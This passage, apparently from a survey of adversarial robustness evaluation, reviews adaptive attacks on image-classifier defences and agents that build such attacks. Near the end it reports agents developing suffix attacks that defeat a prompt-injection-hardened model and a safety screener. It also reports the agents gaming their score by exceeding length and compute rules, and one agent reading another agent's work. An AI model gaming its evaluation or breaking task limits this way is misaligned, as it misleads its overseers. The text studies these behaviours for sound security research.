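α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c × (cat logit − dummy cat logit)))

The weight α shifts the attack's effort towards lowering whichever of the two logits is higher. With c = 2, α in the second row is 0.002, so nearly all the effort goes into lowering "dummy cat". Yu and colleagues found that the best value of c for one of the models was close to 2. They also divide the logits by the gap between the highest two, so that large logits do not make the gradient vanish.

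They attacked CIFAR-10 networks that combined DUCAT with three kinds of adversarial training, at a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Fitted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency | 89.51% | 57.18% | 31.32% |

A chart in the same paper gives 56.80% and 26.42% for the first network, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is about 30 points either way. The fitted attack used 1,000 steps, but a version with 100 steps reduced the first network's accuracy to 32.01%, so the difference is not due to extra computing.

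A simpler fix would be to keep the larger logit from each pair and run AutoAttack on the resulting ten. Yu and colleagues don't report this test, so it is unclear how much of the drop requires their particular loss. Either way, the dummy classes do little for robustness. The first network's 29.52% is well below the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' network kept under AutoAttack, though the two networks differ in architecture.

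### Thirteen defences in 2020

By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether these attacks were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences, taking only one when several shared an idea. They published the results for all thirteen, so they did not select defences by whether they broke. But they chose the sample deliberately rather than at random, so it can't show what share of all defences would fail.

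"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" reports attacks on thirteen defences. For each defence, the researchers read the paper, wrote down their guesses about why the attacks in it might have failed, and studied the code. They then built a loss, ran an attack, and used the result to revise the loss or the search. All thirteen defences proved less robust than claimed. The designers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

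For these defences, the comparison is in accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Main idea | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest outputs in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each learn a different yes-or-no task | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble Diversity (budget 0.01) | Trains several networks to disagree about wrong classes | 48.4% | 0% |
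| Pang and colleagues' 2020 defence | Uses a different training loss | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Mixup Inference | Blends the input with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes and reconstructs pixels | 50% | 32% |
| Yin and colleagues' detectors, second version | Trains one detector per class | 55% | 37% |

Some attacks are measured by the size of the change needed to fool the network. One defence against attacks that change only a few pixels reportedly kept over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 pixels changed. Tramèr and colleagues needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels to fool it, about the same as for an undefended network. A detector for attacks on speech recognition raised the change an attacker needed only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 sound levels.

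No single attack worked on all thirteen defences, because the original attacks had failed for unrelated reasons. Breaking Ensemble Diversity required no new idea. Its designers had run PGD for only 10 steps, and the steps were too short. Longer steps reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Three repeats brought it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the decision boundary towards it, reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating that attack a few times reduced it to 0%.

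The standard attack on the error-correcting codes defence failed because needless arithmetic caused rounding errors that ruined the gradient. The implementation squashed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, and then applied a softmax and a second logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squashing and the first logarithm and switched to the margin loss, which reduced accuracy under attack from 57% to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with five random starts, reduced it to below 5%.

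Hu and colleagues' detector required a new kind of search. It rejects an image if noise changes the prediction too much, and also if an attack needs too many steps to change the label. An adversarial image must be neither too close to the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, nor too far from it. Hu and colleagues had tried to find such images using a loss with four competing terms. Tramèr and colleagues first made an adversarial example that the network misclassified with high confidence, then searched the straight line between it and the original image for a point that passed both checks.

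Matching an attack's loss closely to how a defence works can help in some cases and be unnecessary in others. EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks that store numbers with different precision. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities, although they knew that this does not match a majority vote. They expected to need a better loss, but this attack reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5%.

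They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but their evidence supports only the claim that no fixed attack they knew of would have sufficed. It does not rule out a program that chooses among repairs to an attack or writes new ones. The difficult part of fitting their attacks was working out why earlier attacks had failed. The fitted attacks used only known tools and were simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers.

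### k-Winners-Take-All from claim to break

Xiao and colleagues designed k-Winners-Take-All to disrupt gradients. In an ordinary network, each neuron passes on its output if it is positive. In theirs, each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Suppose four neurons produce 0.90, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10, and k is 2. The layer passes on (0.90, 0.50, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 0.51, the layer passes on (0.90, 0, 0.51, 0). The next layer receives a very different input, and such switches happen throughout the network.

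The version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked keeps a tenth of the outputs in each layer. Xiao and colleagues claimed that its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, was 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. Their evidence included gradient attacks with 20 to 40 steps and no repeats, and transfer attacks from a separately trained copy of the network.

Tramèr and colleagues particularly doubted the transfer attacks, because two networks with the same architecture can still represent images quite differently. Xiao and colleagues had called these the strongest black-box attacks, but they reported no attacks that query the defended network directly and use its scores or labels.

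The first attack was PGD with 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down without a clear trend, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. Next, the gap between the two highest logits was plotted along a random direction from an image. Even within a change of 0.1%, the curve consisted of flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. A gradient describes the slope of one stretch but doesn't capture the jumps, which account for most of the change over a longer distance.

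The final attack therefore measures the slope over a wider area. At each step, it estimates the average gradient from 20,000 random changes to the image, with a typical size of 8/255 per colour value. The jumps largely average out, leaving the overall trend. After 100 steps, the attack had reduced accuracy to 0% for the network with ordinary training and 0.16% for the one with adversarial training.

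The attack needs about two million evaluations per image, but requiring that much computation does not make the network robust. Adversarial training alone leaves a network of this size with more than 40% accuracy under attack, so adding the defence removed nearly all of the benefit. The attack's random changes resemble EOT, although k-Winners-Take-All itself involves no randomness. Averaging helps whenever the gradient at a single point poorly represents how the function behaves nearby.

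### Two warning signs in AutoAttack's results

The pattern of results across several standard attacks can reveal that some of them are failing. Croce and Hein tested a network by Pang and colleagues and one by Xiao and colleagues, both on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255:

| Attack | Pang and colleagues' network | Xiao and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.52% | 79.28% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% | 39.99% |
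| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 0.00% | 32.34% |
| Targeted FAB | 0.00% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 20.44% |
| All four combined | 0.00% | 18.50% |
| Original paper's figure | 31.4% | 52.4% |

Two versions of Auto-PGD give accuracies 89 points apart on Pang and colleagues' network. They search in the same way but use different losses, so the problem must lie mainly in the loss. Tramèr and colleagues found that the defence's highest logit was near 0 and the others were near −200. With gaps that large, the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. Their fitted attack avoided the softmax and reduced accuracy to under 0.5%. AutoAttack, a standard attack, has a repair for this problem built in. Its DLR loss is unaffected by the scale of the logits, so it reached 0% without any fitting.

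Xiao and colleagues' network is larger and uses the k-Winners-Take-All defence. Changing the loss helps only a little, and FAB breaks no images. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy to 20.44%. This is at least 11 points below the result of any gradient attack, which suggests that the gradients are misleading.

Such a sign does not show what the true accuracy is. Running Square Attack with more queries and restarts lowered the measured accuracy to about 8%, and the fitted attack on the smaller network suggests that the true accuracy is close to zero.

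### Diagnostic tests and their limits

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of the gradients:

- an attack with one step beats an attack with many;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box attack;
- random guesses within the budget find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses;
- a larger budget does not raise the attack success rate;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.

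Each of these would be impossible if the attack worked as well as it should. A larger budget, for example, includes every change that a smaller one allows.

Several defences had shown such signs before anyone broke them. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% under adversarial examples transferred from another network. The error-correcting codes defence had a reported accuracy of almost 40% at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every image the same grey. Its designers took the fall in accuracy as the budget grew as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy should have fallen much further.

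In a 2019 paper, Carlini and colleagues expanded these signs into a longer checklist. They advise testers to state the threat model, run an adaptive attack, add steps and restarts until the result stops changing, try attacks that don't use gradients, plot accuracy against the budget, and release the model and code. Croce and Hein found that even papers whose authors tried to follow this advice could overstate robustness. Most items require judgement, and the tester still has to invent the adaptive attack.

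Pintor and colleagues tried to make the diagnosis more automatic in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022). Their indicators, taken from the record of an attack's run, show whether the gradient is missing or zero, whether the model's output varies from run to run, and whether the loss was still improving when the attack stopped. They also show whether the attack found an adversarial example but returned a later, unsuccessful image, whether an attack that worked on a substitute model failed on the real one, and whether an attack failed even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Each indicator suggests a fix, such as BPDA, EOT or more steps.

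Zimmermann and colleagues test an attack by planting adversarial examples for it to find. For each test image, they sample points close to the image and at least one point near the edge of the perturbation budget. They then replace the network's last layer with one trained to put the edge points in a different class from the rest. Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed this test.

An attack that passes the test can find the planted adversarial examples, but adversarial examples on the original network may be harder to find. The test also replaces the network's last layer, so it may miss a fault in that layer. And because the test builds a new two-class problem, it cannot show that the attack's loss suits the original defence, which may include detectors or dummy classes.

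Convergence checks also cannot detect a badly chosen loss. Running an attack for more steps can show that it has reached the highest loss it can, even if that loss rewards the wrong thing. Tramèr and colleagues at first thought Yin and colleagues' detectors would withstand their attacks, because the design was simple and the evaluation looked sound. The only fault they found was in the loss. They then checked their own attack by running it for 200 steps with ten restarts, which lowered accuracy by only one more point. They consider a much stronger attack unlikely, but acknowledge that without a certificate their figure remains an estimate.

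Comparing an attack's results under different losses can sometimes reveal that its objective is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues report that changing from cross-entropy to the margin loss usually moves a PGD result by a few points at most, so they became suspicious of Hu and colleagues' evaluation when they saw a gap of more than 20 points. The cause was a version of PGD that left out the sign function. In Yu and colleagues' results for the DUCAT network trained with PGD, accuracy was 62.71% under cross-entropy and 73.03% under a Carlini–Wagner attack. This gap also suggests that something is wrong, but to find out what, a tester would have to read how the defence turns its 20 logits into an answer.

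## Automating the design of fitted attacks

Tramèr and colleagues fitted their attacks by hand, using known tools, but a program can try combinations of these tools much faster. The first such programs chose from a fixed menu of attacks, losses and repairs. Newer ones use agents, which are language models that write code, run it and revise it based on the results. An agent can try attacks that aren't on any menu, but it can get stuck on the defence's code or raise its score without improving the attack.

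### Searching a menu of known repairs

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, took published adaptive attacks apart and sorted the pieces into three groups:

- Attacks and their settings. The menu has eight attacks, including FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack. The program also sets the number of steps and decides whether to start at random points, repeat the attack or average the gradient over random draws.
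- Losses. These include cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR. The program can apply a loss to logits or probabilities and can aim at one wrong class or at any. Another option is to match the logits of an ordinary image, as Tramèr and colleagues did to fool Roth and colleagues' detector.
- Changes to the network. The program can delete a layer whose input and output have the same size, or apply BPDA to a step that blocks the gradient.

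Deleting a layer produces a different network, so the program uses the changed network only to find candidate images. An attack succeeds only if its image also fools the original network.

Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, first tries the possible changes to the network with Auto-PGD and keeps the most effective. It then looks for an attack:

1. Try 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images. A statistical model uses the results so far to suggest the next combination.
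2. Keep the best 16 and test them on 200 images, then keep the best 4 and test them on 400. Keep the winner.
3. Set aside the images that the winner breaks and search again on the rest, until there are three attacks to run in sequence.

Each of these searches runs about 11,000 attacks, each on a single image. Testing all 64 combinations on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 640,000 attacks. With only 100 images, several combinations may succeed on the same number of them, so the program uses the loss to break ties.

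### What the menu search found

Yao and colleagues compared their tool with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 models. They added BPDA to AutoAttack, because otherwise its gradient attacks would have failed on several of the defences. These are some of the results, as measured robust accuracy:

| Defence | Budget | AutoAttack | Menu search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues' detector | 0.03 | 77.64% | 39.54% |
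| Guo and colleagues' transformations | 4/255 | 22.30% | 12.14% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, ordinary training | 4/255 | 19.82% | 11.11% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarial training | 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% |
| Hu and colleagues' detector | 8/255 | 6.25% | 3.07% |
| Gowal and colleagues' adversarial training | 8/255 | 62.80% | 62.79% |

Yao and colleagues report gains of 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points on ten models. The two largest gains required extra computation. Running eight attacks in sequence instead of three reduced the accuracy of Stutz and colleagues' detector to 26.87%. Allowing each attack 30 seconds per image instead of at most 3 reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network to 17.70%, but that attack took 38 hours to run.

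On the other 14 models, the two tools gave similar accuracies, and the attacks the search found typically ran about twice as fast as AutoAttack. This speed-up doesn't count the time the search takes. For Gowal and colleagues' model, the final attack took 226 minutes and AutoAttack took 818, but the search took another 761. The tool therefore saves time only if someone uses the attack it finds more than once.

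The search is good at making choices that a person would have to guess. For thermometer encoding, BPDA with the replacement g(x) = x left 18.5% accuracy, while using a small network trained to imitate the encoding left 3.7%. For a defence that compresses the image as a JPEG file, g(x) = x worked best. Old attacks were also useful. Hu and colleagues' detector catches images that the network misclassifies with unusual confidence, and the search evaded it with a version of PGD too weak to produce such confidence.

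These results probably overstate how well the tool would do on a new kind of defence. Researchers had already broken many of the 24 defences, and Yao and colleagues built the menu from attacks that had broken such defences. A fairer test is to compare the tool with handmade attacks that are not on the menu:

| Defence | Best handmade attack | Menu search |
|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues' detector | 31.6% | 26.87% |
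| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarial training, at 8/255 | 0.16% | 2.31% |
| Hu and colleagues' detector | 0% | 3.07% |

The search's building blocks included the averaging method used in the handmade attack on k-Winners-Take-All, so Yao and colleagues removed it for this test. The search beat one handmade attack and came close to the other two, which is good evidence that different combinations of known parts can exploit the same weakness.

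The menu doesn't include a way to write a new loss for an unfamiliar decision rule or to invent a new kind of search, such as the line search that Tramèr and colleagues used on Hu and colleagues' detector. An ingredient is easy to add, but someone must first realise that it is missing. On five leading models from RobustBench, the search changed the measured accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and every attack it found was a variation of Auto-PGD. This may be because the models are as robust as measured or because the menu lacks the ingredients for a stronger attack.

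### Assembling a suite automatically

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, automated a different job, which is choosing the attacks for a standard suite. Their program, AutoAE, starts with an empty suite and a pool of candidates that includes the attacks in AutoAttack. At each round, it adds the attack and number of steps with the highest value of

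(extra share of images broken) / (number of steps)

It stops when no candidate breaks any more images or when the suite would exceed a limit on total steps.

Suppose there are three candidate attacks and 100 images. A breaks 30 images in 10 steps, B breaks 40 in 50 steps and C breaks 45 in 100 steps. A comes first because it breaks three images per step, the highest rate. Of the images that A missed, B breaks 15 (0.30 per step) and C breaks 25 (0.25 per step). B therefore comes next, although C would break more of the remaining images.

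Liu and colleagues prove that this simple rule gives AutoAE a suite that breaks at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many images as the best possible suite of the same total length. If the best suite would break 90% of the images, AutoAE's must break at least about 57%. The proof relies on the fact that an attack never adds more to a suite than it would add to a smaller part of that suite, because the full suite may already have broken some of the images. The guarantee covers only the pool of attacks, the network and the images used to build the suite.

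Liu and colleagues built one suite for L∞ attacks and one for L2 attacks, each on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They then ran both without changes on 45 leading RobustBench models, some of them trained on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. In all but one case, accuracy was no higher under their suites than under AutoAttack or an earlier automatic method, Composite Adversarial Attack. For 29 models, it was the lowest anyone had measured.

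The earlier method, by Mao and colleagues, runs its attacks in a chain, each starting from the altered image the previous one produced. The combined changes can exceed the budget and then need trimming. AutoAE runs each attack separately from the original image, as AutoAttack does.

AutoAE's suites are standard attacks because they run unchanged on every model, and Liu and colleagues recommend them as a minimum test for new defences. Their success on many models suggests that a suite tuned on one adversarially trained network works well on others. However, RobustBench's entry rules exclude most defences that would need a fitted attack.

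### Agents that attack published defences

A menu search needs a defence that it can already run and take apart. Research code rarely comes in that form, and human attackers spend much of their time making it work. AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that Carlini and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a language-model agent can start with a defence's published code and produce the altered images that defeat it.

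Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 preprints and picked out 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work, often because it relied on outdated software. The final set has 51 implementations of defences from 46 papers. They added 24 similar defences from a Google self-study course, rewritten for teaching to be as short and clear as possible.

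The agent must alter 1,000 images for each defence, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. The agent succeeds if accuracy falls below half the clean value. This rule makes a perfect score impossible if the set contains robust enough models. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network keeps just over half its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack would have failed to break it by this rule.

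Agents designed for other coding benchmarks broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that works in four stages and can read and write files, run code and check whether it has completed a stage. Their first results, from March 2025, covered several models. In the July version, Carlini and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 and a combination of several agents:

| Agent | Research code | Teaching versions |
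|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than its predecessor on research code but worse on the teaching versions, so skill on the teaching versions is a poor predictor of skill on real code. Models trained to reason at length before answering did worse in the March tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also succeeded less often when a reasoning model, o3-mini, advised it after every five actions.

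### Where the agents got stuck

The four stages show how far the agent got with each defence. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 51 research implementations, the results were:

| Stage | Completed | Main reasons for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defence on an array of pixel values | 31 | Complicated Python code was hard to convert; random outputs did not match exactly |
| Make a gradient available | 22 | Some component had no simple replacement |
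| Run FGSM | 13 | The gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction |
| Run PGD | 11 | The defence had obfuscated gradients |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before the agent had attacked anything. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the outdated first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the other 35 defences, or 31%.

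The later failures are more relevant to fitting an attack. In one case, the agent wrote its own gradient for a blocked step. The code ran, but it only returned the sum of the image's pixels, which doesn't show how to change the image. When a defence had obfuscated gradients that pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the right fix.

The four stages may have made some defences harder to break than necessary, because they lead only to PGD, which needs gradients. Carlini and colleagues point out that gradient-free attacks alone can break many defences, so an agent that couldn't obtain a gradient might still have succeeded with Square Attack.

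Some of the defences had already been broken in published papers, which the language models may have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues gave the agent the relevant attack paper and found that this hardly helped. This suggests that having seen the papers did little to inflate the 2025 results, but a better model could make more use of a published attack. They also caution that an agent's success doesn't prove that the original defence is broken, since some of the implementations tested are simplified or have poorly chosen settings.

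The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no attacking model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and there seem to be no published figures for 2026 models. All of these percentages therefore describe agents more than a year old. Current agents would probably do better, at least at the first stage, which is mostly ordinary programming.

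### Agents that rewrite attack algorithms

In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave newer agents the different task of improving the attack algorithms themselves. These algorithms attack language models whose weights are available. Each one searches for a short suffix that, when added to the input, makes the model produce a chosen text. The agent writes the program that runs this search.

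The agent starts with the code and scores for 33 published methods, many of them derived from greedy coordinate gradient. It then repeatedly studies the existing methods, writes a new one, runs it on graphics processors and reads the result. The score is the attack's average loss, and lower is better. Every method gets the same amount of computation per attack.

In the main experiment, the texts were random sequences of ten word pieces, so that an algorithm could not do well by exploiting their meaning. Claude Opus 4.6 ran 100 experiments, beginning with a model called Qwen-2.5-7B and moving on to Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B when progress slowed. For comparison, Panfilov and colleagues used Optuna, a program that automatically tunes an algorithm's settings, with 100 trials for each of the 25 best older methods.

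The best loss that Optuna reached on Qwen-2.5-7B was 1.41. The agent's sixth version already beat this, and version 82 reached 0.12. Optuna's later gains also failed to carry over to new target texts, while the agent's did. Averaged over five models and new targets, version 82 had a loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned older method. The results for each model are less consistent:

| Model under attack | Agent's version 82 | Best older method |
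|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.27 | 2.24 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.49 | 3.05 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.33 | 2.44 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.41 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 2.01 |

The right-hand column favours the older methods because it takes the best of 45 results separately for each model. Still, version 82 lost clearly on two of the five models, including Llama-2-7B, which had been used in 44 of the 100 experiments. The agent found an algorithm that is better on average, but a tester who ran only that algorithm would sometimes miss a stronger attack.

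Panfilov and colleagues then tried the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that Meta trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model reads. The attack had to make the model output one fixed word instead of following the user's request. The best algorithms from Claude and another agent, Kimi K2.6, succeeded on all 50 test requests. The best tuned older method succeeded on 41 (82%), and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The agents had developed their algorithms on other models and for another task, so the improvement was not specific to those models.

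The size of the gap depends on how well the older methods are tuned. In an earlier abstract, Panfilov and colleagues gave 56% for the best older method, and tuning probably explains much of the rise to 82%. An attacker who can submit only text might also succeed less than 100% of the time. The attacks feed word pieces directly to the model, and some of the suffixes may split into different pieces when typed as ordinary text.

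The agents' algorithms also outperformed the older ones against an OpenAI model that screens messages for safety.

### How much the agents invented

Most of the progress came from combining and tuning published methods. In the main experiment, the agent's first version mixed several techniques and reached a loss of 5.24. Version 6 combined two other techniques: ADC, which begins with blends of many word pieces and gradually forces each blend towards a single piece, and a method that weakens part of the gradient as it passes back through the network. After some tuning, it reached 0.54. Version 26 merged this combination with a different way of adding up the loss, and 46 further variants that changed only the settings brought the loss down to 0.12. Kimi K2.6 independently produced nearly the same algorithm.

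Panfilov and colleagues tested how much the agents relied on the library by giving them only greedy coordinate gradient to start with. The agents could still use the internet. The best losses on Qwen-2.5-7B were much worse:

| Agent | All 33 methods | Greedy coordinate gradient only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

Without the library, even the better agent did worse than Optuna, which had reached 1.41 by adjusting the settings of a published method. Claude found one relevant method online and downloaded a small model to help with the search, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept tuning the method it had been given.

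Panfilov and colleagues say they saw no fundamental novelty in the algorithms. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape a stalled search, such as replacing some word pieces at random after a number of steps without progress. The researchers suspect this is partly because their setup let the agent run only complete attacks, with no easy way to try out half-formed ideas, but they did not test another setup. The agents resemble Yao and colleagues' menu search more than the word "novel" in the paper's abstract suggests. They have a larger menu and can rewrite the items on it, but they still depend on what people have already published.

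### Gaming the score

The agents sometimes lowered the loss without finding a better algorithm. In the task with random targets, the suffix could be longer than the target text, so within eight attempts GPT-5.5 put the target into the starting suffix, where the model could easily repeat it. The loss on new targets fell to 0.04, the lowest of any agent. But against Meta-SecAlign-70B, this version of the attack did worse than the tuned older methods. Panfilov and colleagues told the agent to stop using the trick and left this version out of their main comparison.

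In one run against the screening model, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions and began to game the score. It made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random starting points, and began each attack with the best suffix from the previous one, which got around the limit on computation. The training loss fell from 1.19 to 0.03, but the gains did not carry over to new cases. In another run, GPT-5.5 found that a Claude agent was using the same processors, read that agent's solutions, and tried to build on them. Panfilov and colleagues stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

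Testing every method on cases the agent had never seen caught the tricks that lowered only the training loss. But new cases can miss some shortcuts. GPT-5.5's shortcut also worked on new random targets, and only a test on a different task showed that the algorithm was not generally better.

Testers who use an agent to attack a defence can check every adversarial example against the threat model, so a false success is easy to reject. The more serious risk is that the agent concentrates on improving its score and never attacks the defence properly. The defence would then survive, and a low training loss would make the weak test look thorough.

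### Agents as a minimum bar

Panfilov and colleagues propose that every new defence should have to withstand an agent of this kind, and argue that a defence's claims of robustness are not credible if it can't. This part of the proposal is sound, because a valid adversarial example counts against a defence however it was found. Standard attacks are also too weak a test. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of twelve defences for language models, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, whereas a fixed attack had failed in all of them.

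The cost is moderate. Panfilov and colleagues used five data-centre graphics processors and a subscription costing $20 to $200 for each run. Carlini and colleagues' agents cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

It is less clear whether current agents can fit an attack to an unfamiliar defence. The algorithms that broke Meta-SecAlign-70B were developed on other models and ran on it unchanged, so the agents in that experiment had produced better standard attacks. AutoAdvExBench tests fitting more directly, and the agents evaluated on it failed to repair misleading gradients. Newer agents may have learned to do this, but neither study shows that they have.

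The benchmark may also make the proposal look less practical than it is. A defence's designers have working code and know which steps block the gradient, so their task is closer to attacking the teaching versions, where the best combination of agents broke 87%, than the research code, where it broke 37%. They could give the agent a clean version of the defence and a library of known attacks. But designers have little reason to make the agent as strong as possible, so an independent test would be more convincing.

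How severely a defence has been tested also depends on which agent attacked it. On new targets for Qwen-2.5-7B, the best algorithm from Kimi K2.6 had a loss of 0.24, while the best from another agent, GLM-5.1, had a loss of 3.64, worse than the best tuned older method. Similarly, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of attacks on language-model agents, pooling three attacking models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single model did. One agent's failure is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust, and a claim based on it should name the agent, the library, the computing allowance and the number of runs. The claim also goes out of date when a better agent appears, so the defence's designers need to release the model for others to retest.

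Menu searches and standard suites remain useful alongside agents because their results are easier to reproduce. When Yao and colleagues repeated their search three times on the same model, the accuracies had a standard deviation below 0.2 points. A tester can run all three kinds of attack and combine the results using AutoAttack's worst-case rule. If the agent finds nothing against an image classifier, the tester can check the agent's final attack with Zimmermann and colleagues' planted adversarial examples.

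## Defences that adapt to their inputs or attackers

An adaptive defence may clean up each image before classifying it, block users who submit many similar images, or learn from each new attack. Its measured robust accuracy depends on whether the attacker or the defence acts last, and on how well the attacker can predict the defence's next change.

### The order of moves

Suppose that a defender has two classifiers, A and B, and an attacker has two ways to change an image. Each classifier fails on one of them:

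| | Change 1 | Change 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | wrong | right |
| Classifier B | right | wrong |

An attacker who knows which classifier is running picks the change that fools it, so the error rate is 100%. A defender who knows the change before picking a classifier gets an error rate of 0%. If they choose at the same time, let q be the probability of classifier A and r the probability of change 1. The error rate is

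q × r + (1 − q) × (1 − r)

This is 50% whatever the attacker does if q = 1/2, and whatever the defender does if r = 1/2. So if both toss a coin, neither can do better by switching strategy.

For any pair of fixed choices, one side would gain by switching. In the terms of *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), the game has no pure Nash equilibrium. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) points out that the full game between classifiers and adversarial examples does not always have one either. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, if both sides can randomise, there are strategies for which neither side can gain more than a tiny amount by switching.

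In a white-box test of a fixed model, the attacker chooses an input after seeing how the model works. This is still true of a defence that adjusts to each image by a fixed rule, because the rule and the classifier together form a larger classifier. The defence acts after the image arrives, but the attacker can run the same rule in advance and see the result. The defender gains only from something the attacker can't predict, such as a coin toss or a later round of training.

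Choosing among classifiers at random gives limited protection. If the defence fails on an image half the time, an attacker who submits that image ten times has a 99.9% chance of at least one success. Random choice also helps only if different changes to an image fool different classifiers, and the success of transfer attacks shows that the same changes often fool separate networks.

### Defences that optimise for each query

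Test-time defences run an optimisation for every image they receive. Some change the image before passing it to an ordinary classifier, and others adjust the network's weights or internal outputs. Designers hope that a defence that can alter each image will undo changes that would fool a fixed network.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine of them on CIFAR-10. The budget was 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where it was 2/255. The cost is the time per image relative to the same network without the defence, and the last column gives that network's robust accuracy:

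| Defence and what it does | Cost | Claimed | Retested | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF: passes internal features through a differential equation meant to cancel small changes | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| HD: changes the image to raise the loss for all classes at once | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversary: changes the image to raise confidence in its current label | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
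| AID-purifier: changes the image until a detector rates it as less suspicious | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Mao and colleagues' defence: changes the image to restore structure that natural images share | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| SOAP: changes the image until two altered copies get similar outputs | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| ATLD+: moves the image one step towards what a second network rates as clean | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
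| ADP: adds noise and removes it with a learned denoiser | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Closed-loop control: adds corrections to each layer's output | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |

Closed-loop control's designers had claimed an accuracy of about 50% under attack. Croce and colleagues trained their own copy and measured 34.5% with the same kind of attack the designers had used.

The first five defences in the table use networks that were already robust, and none made its network more robust. Four appear to have made it less robust, although most of these tests used 1,000 images, so a drop of one or two points could be due to chance. The other four defences in the table started from networks with little or no robustness and added some. ADP's gain of 33.7 points is substantial, but ordinary adversarial training achieves more without slowing the network down.

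Several of the original tests had the same fault. The designers attacked the network without its defence, then ran the resulting images through the full defence. They used AutoAttack, which returns the original image whenever it fails. It often fails against a robust network, so most of the images were unaltered. SODEF's accuracy on images prepared this way was 60.9%. Croce and colleagues instead kept the image with the highest loss, even if the undefended network still classified it correctly, which lowered accuracy to 52.2%.

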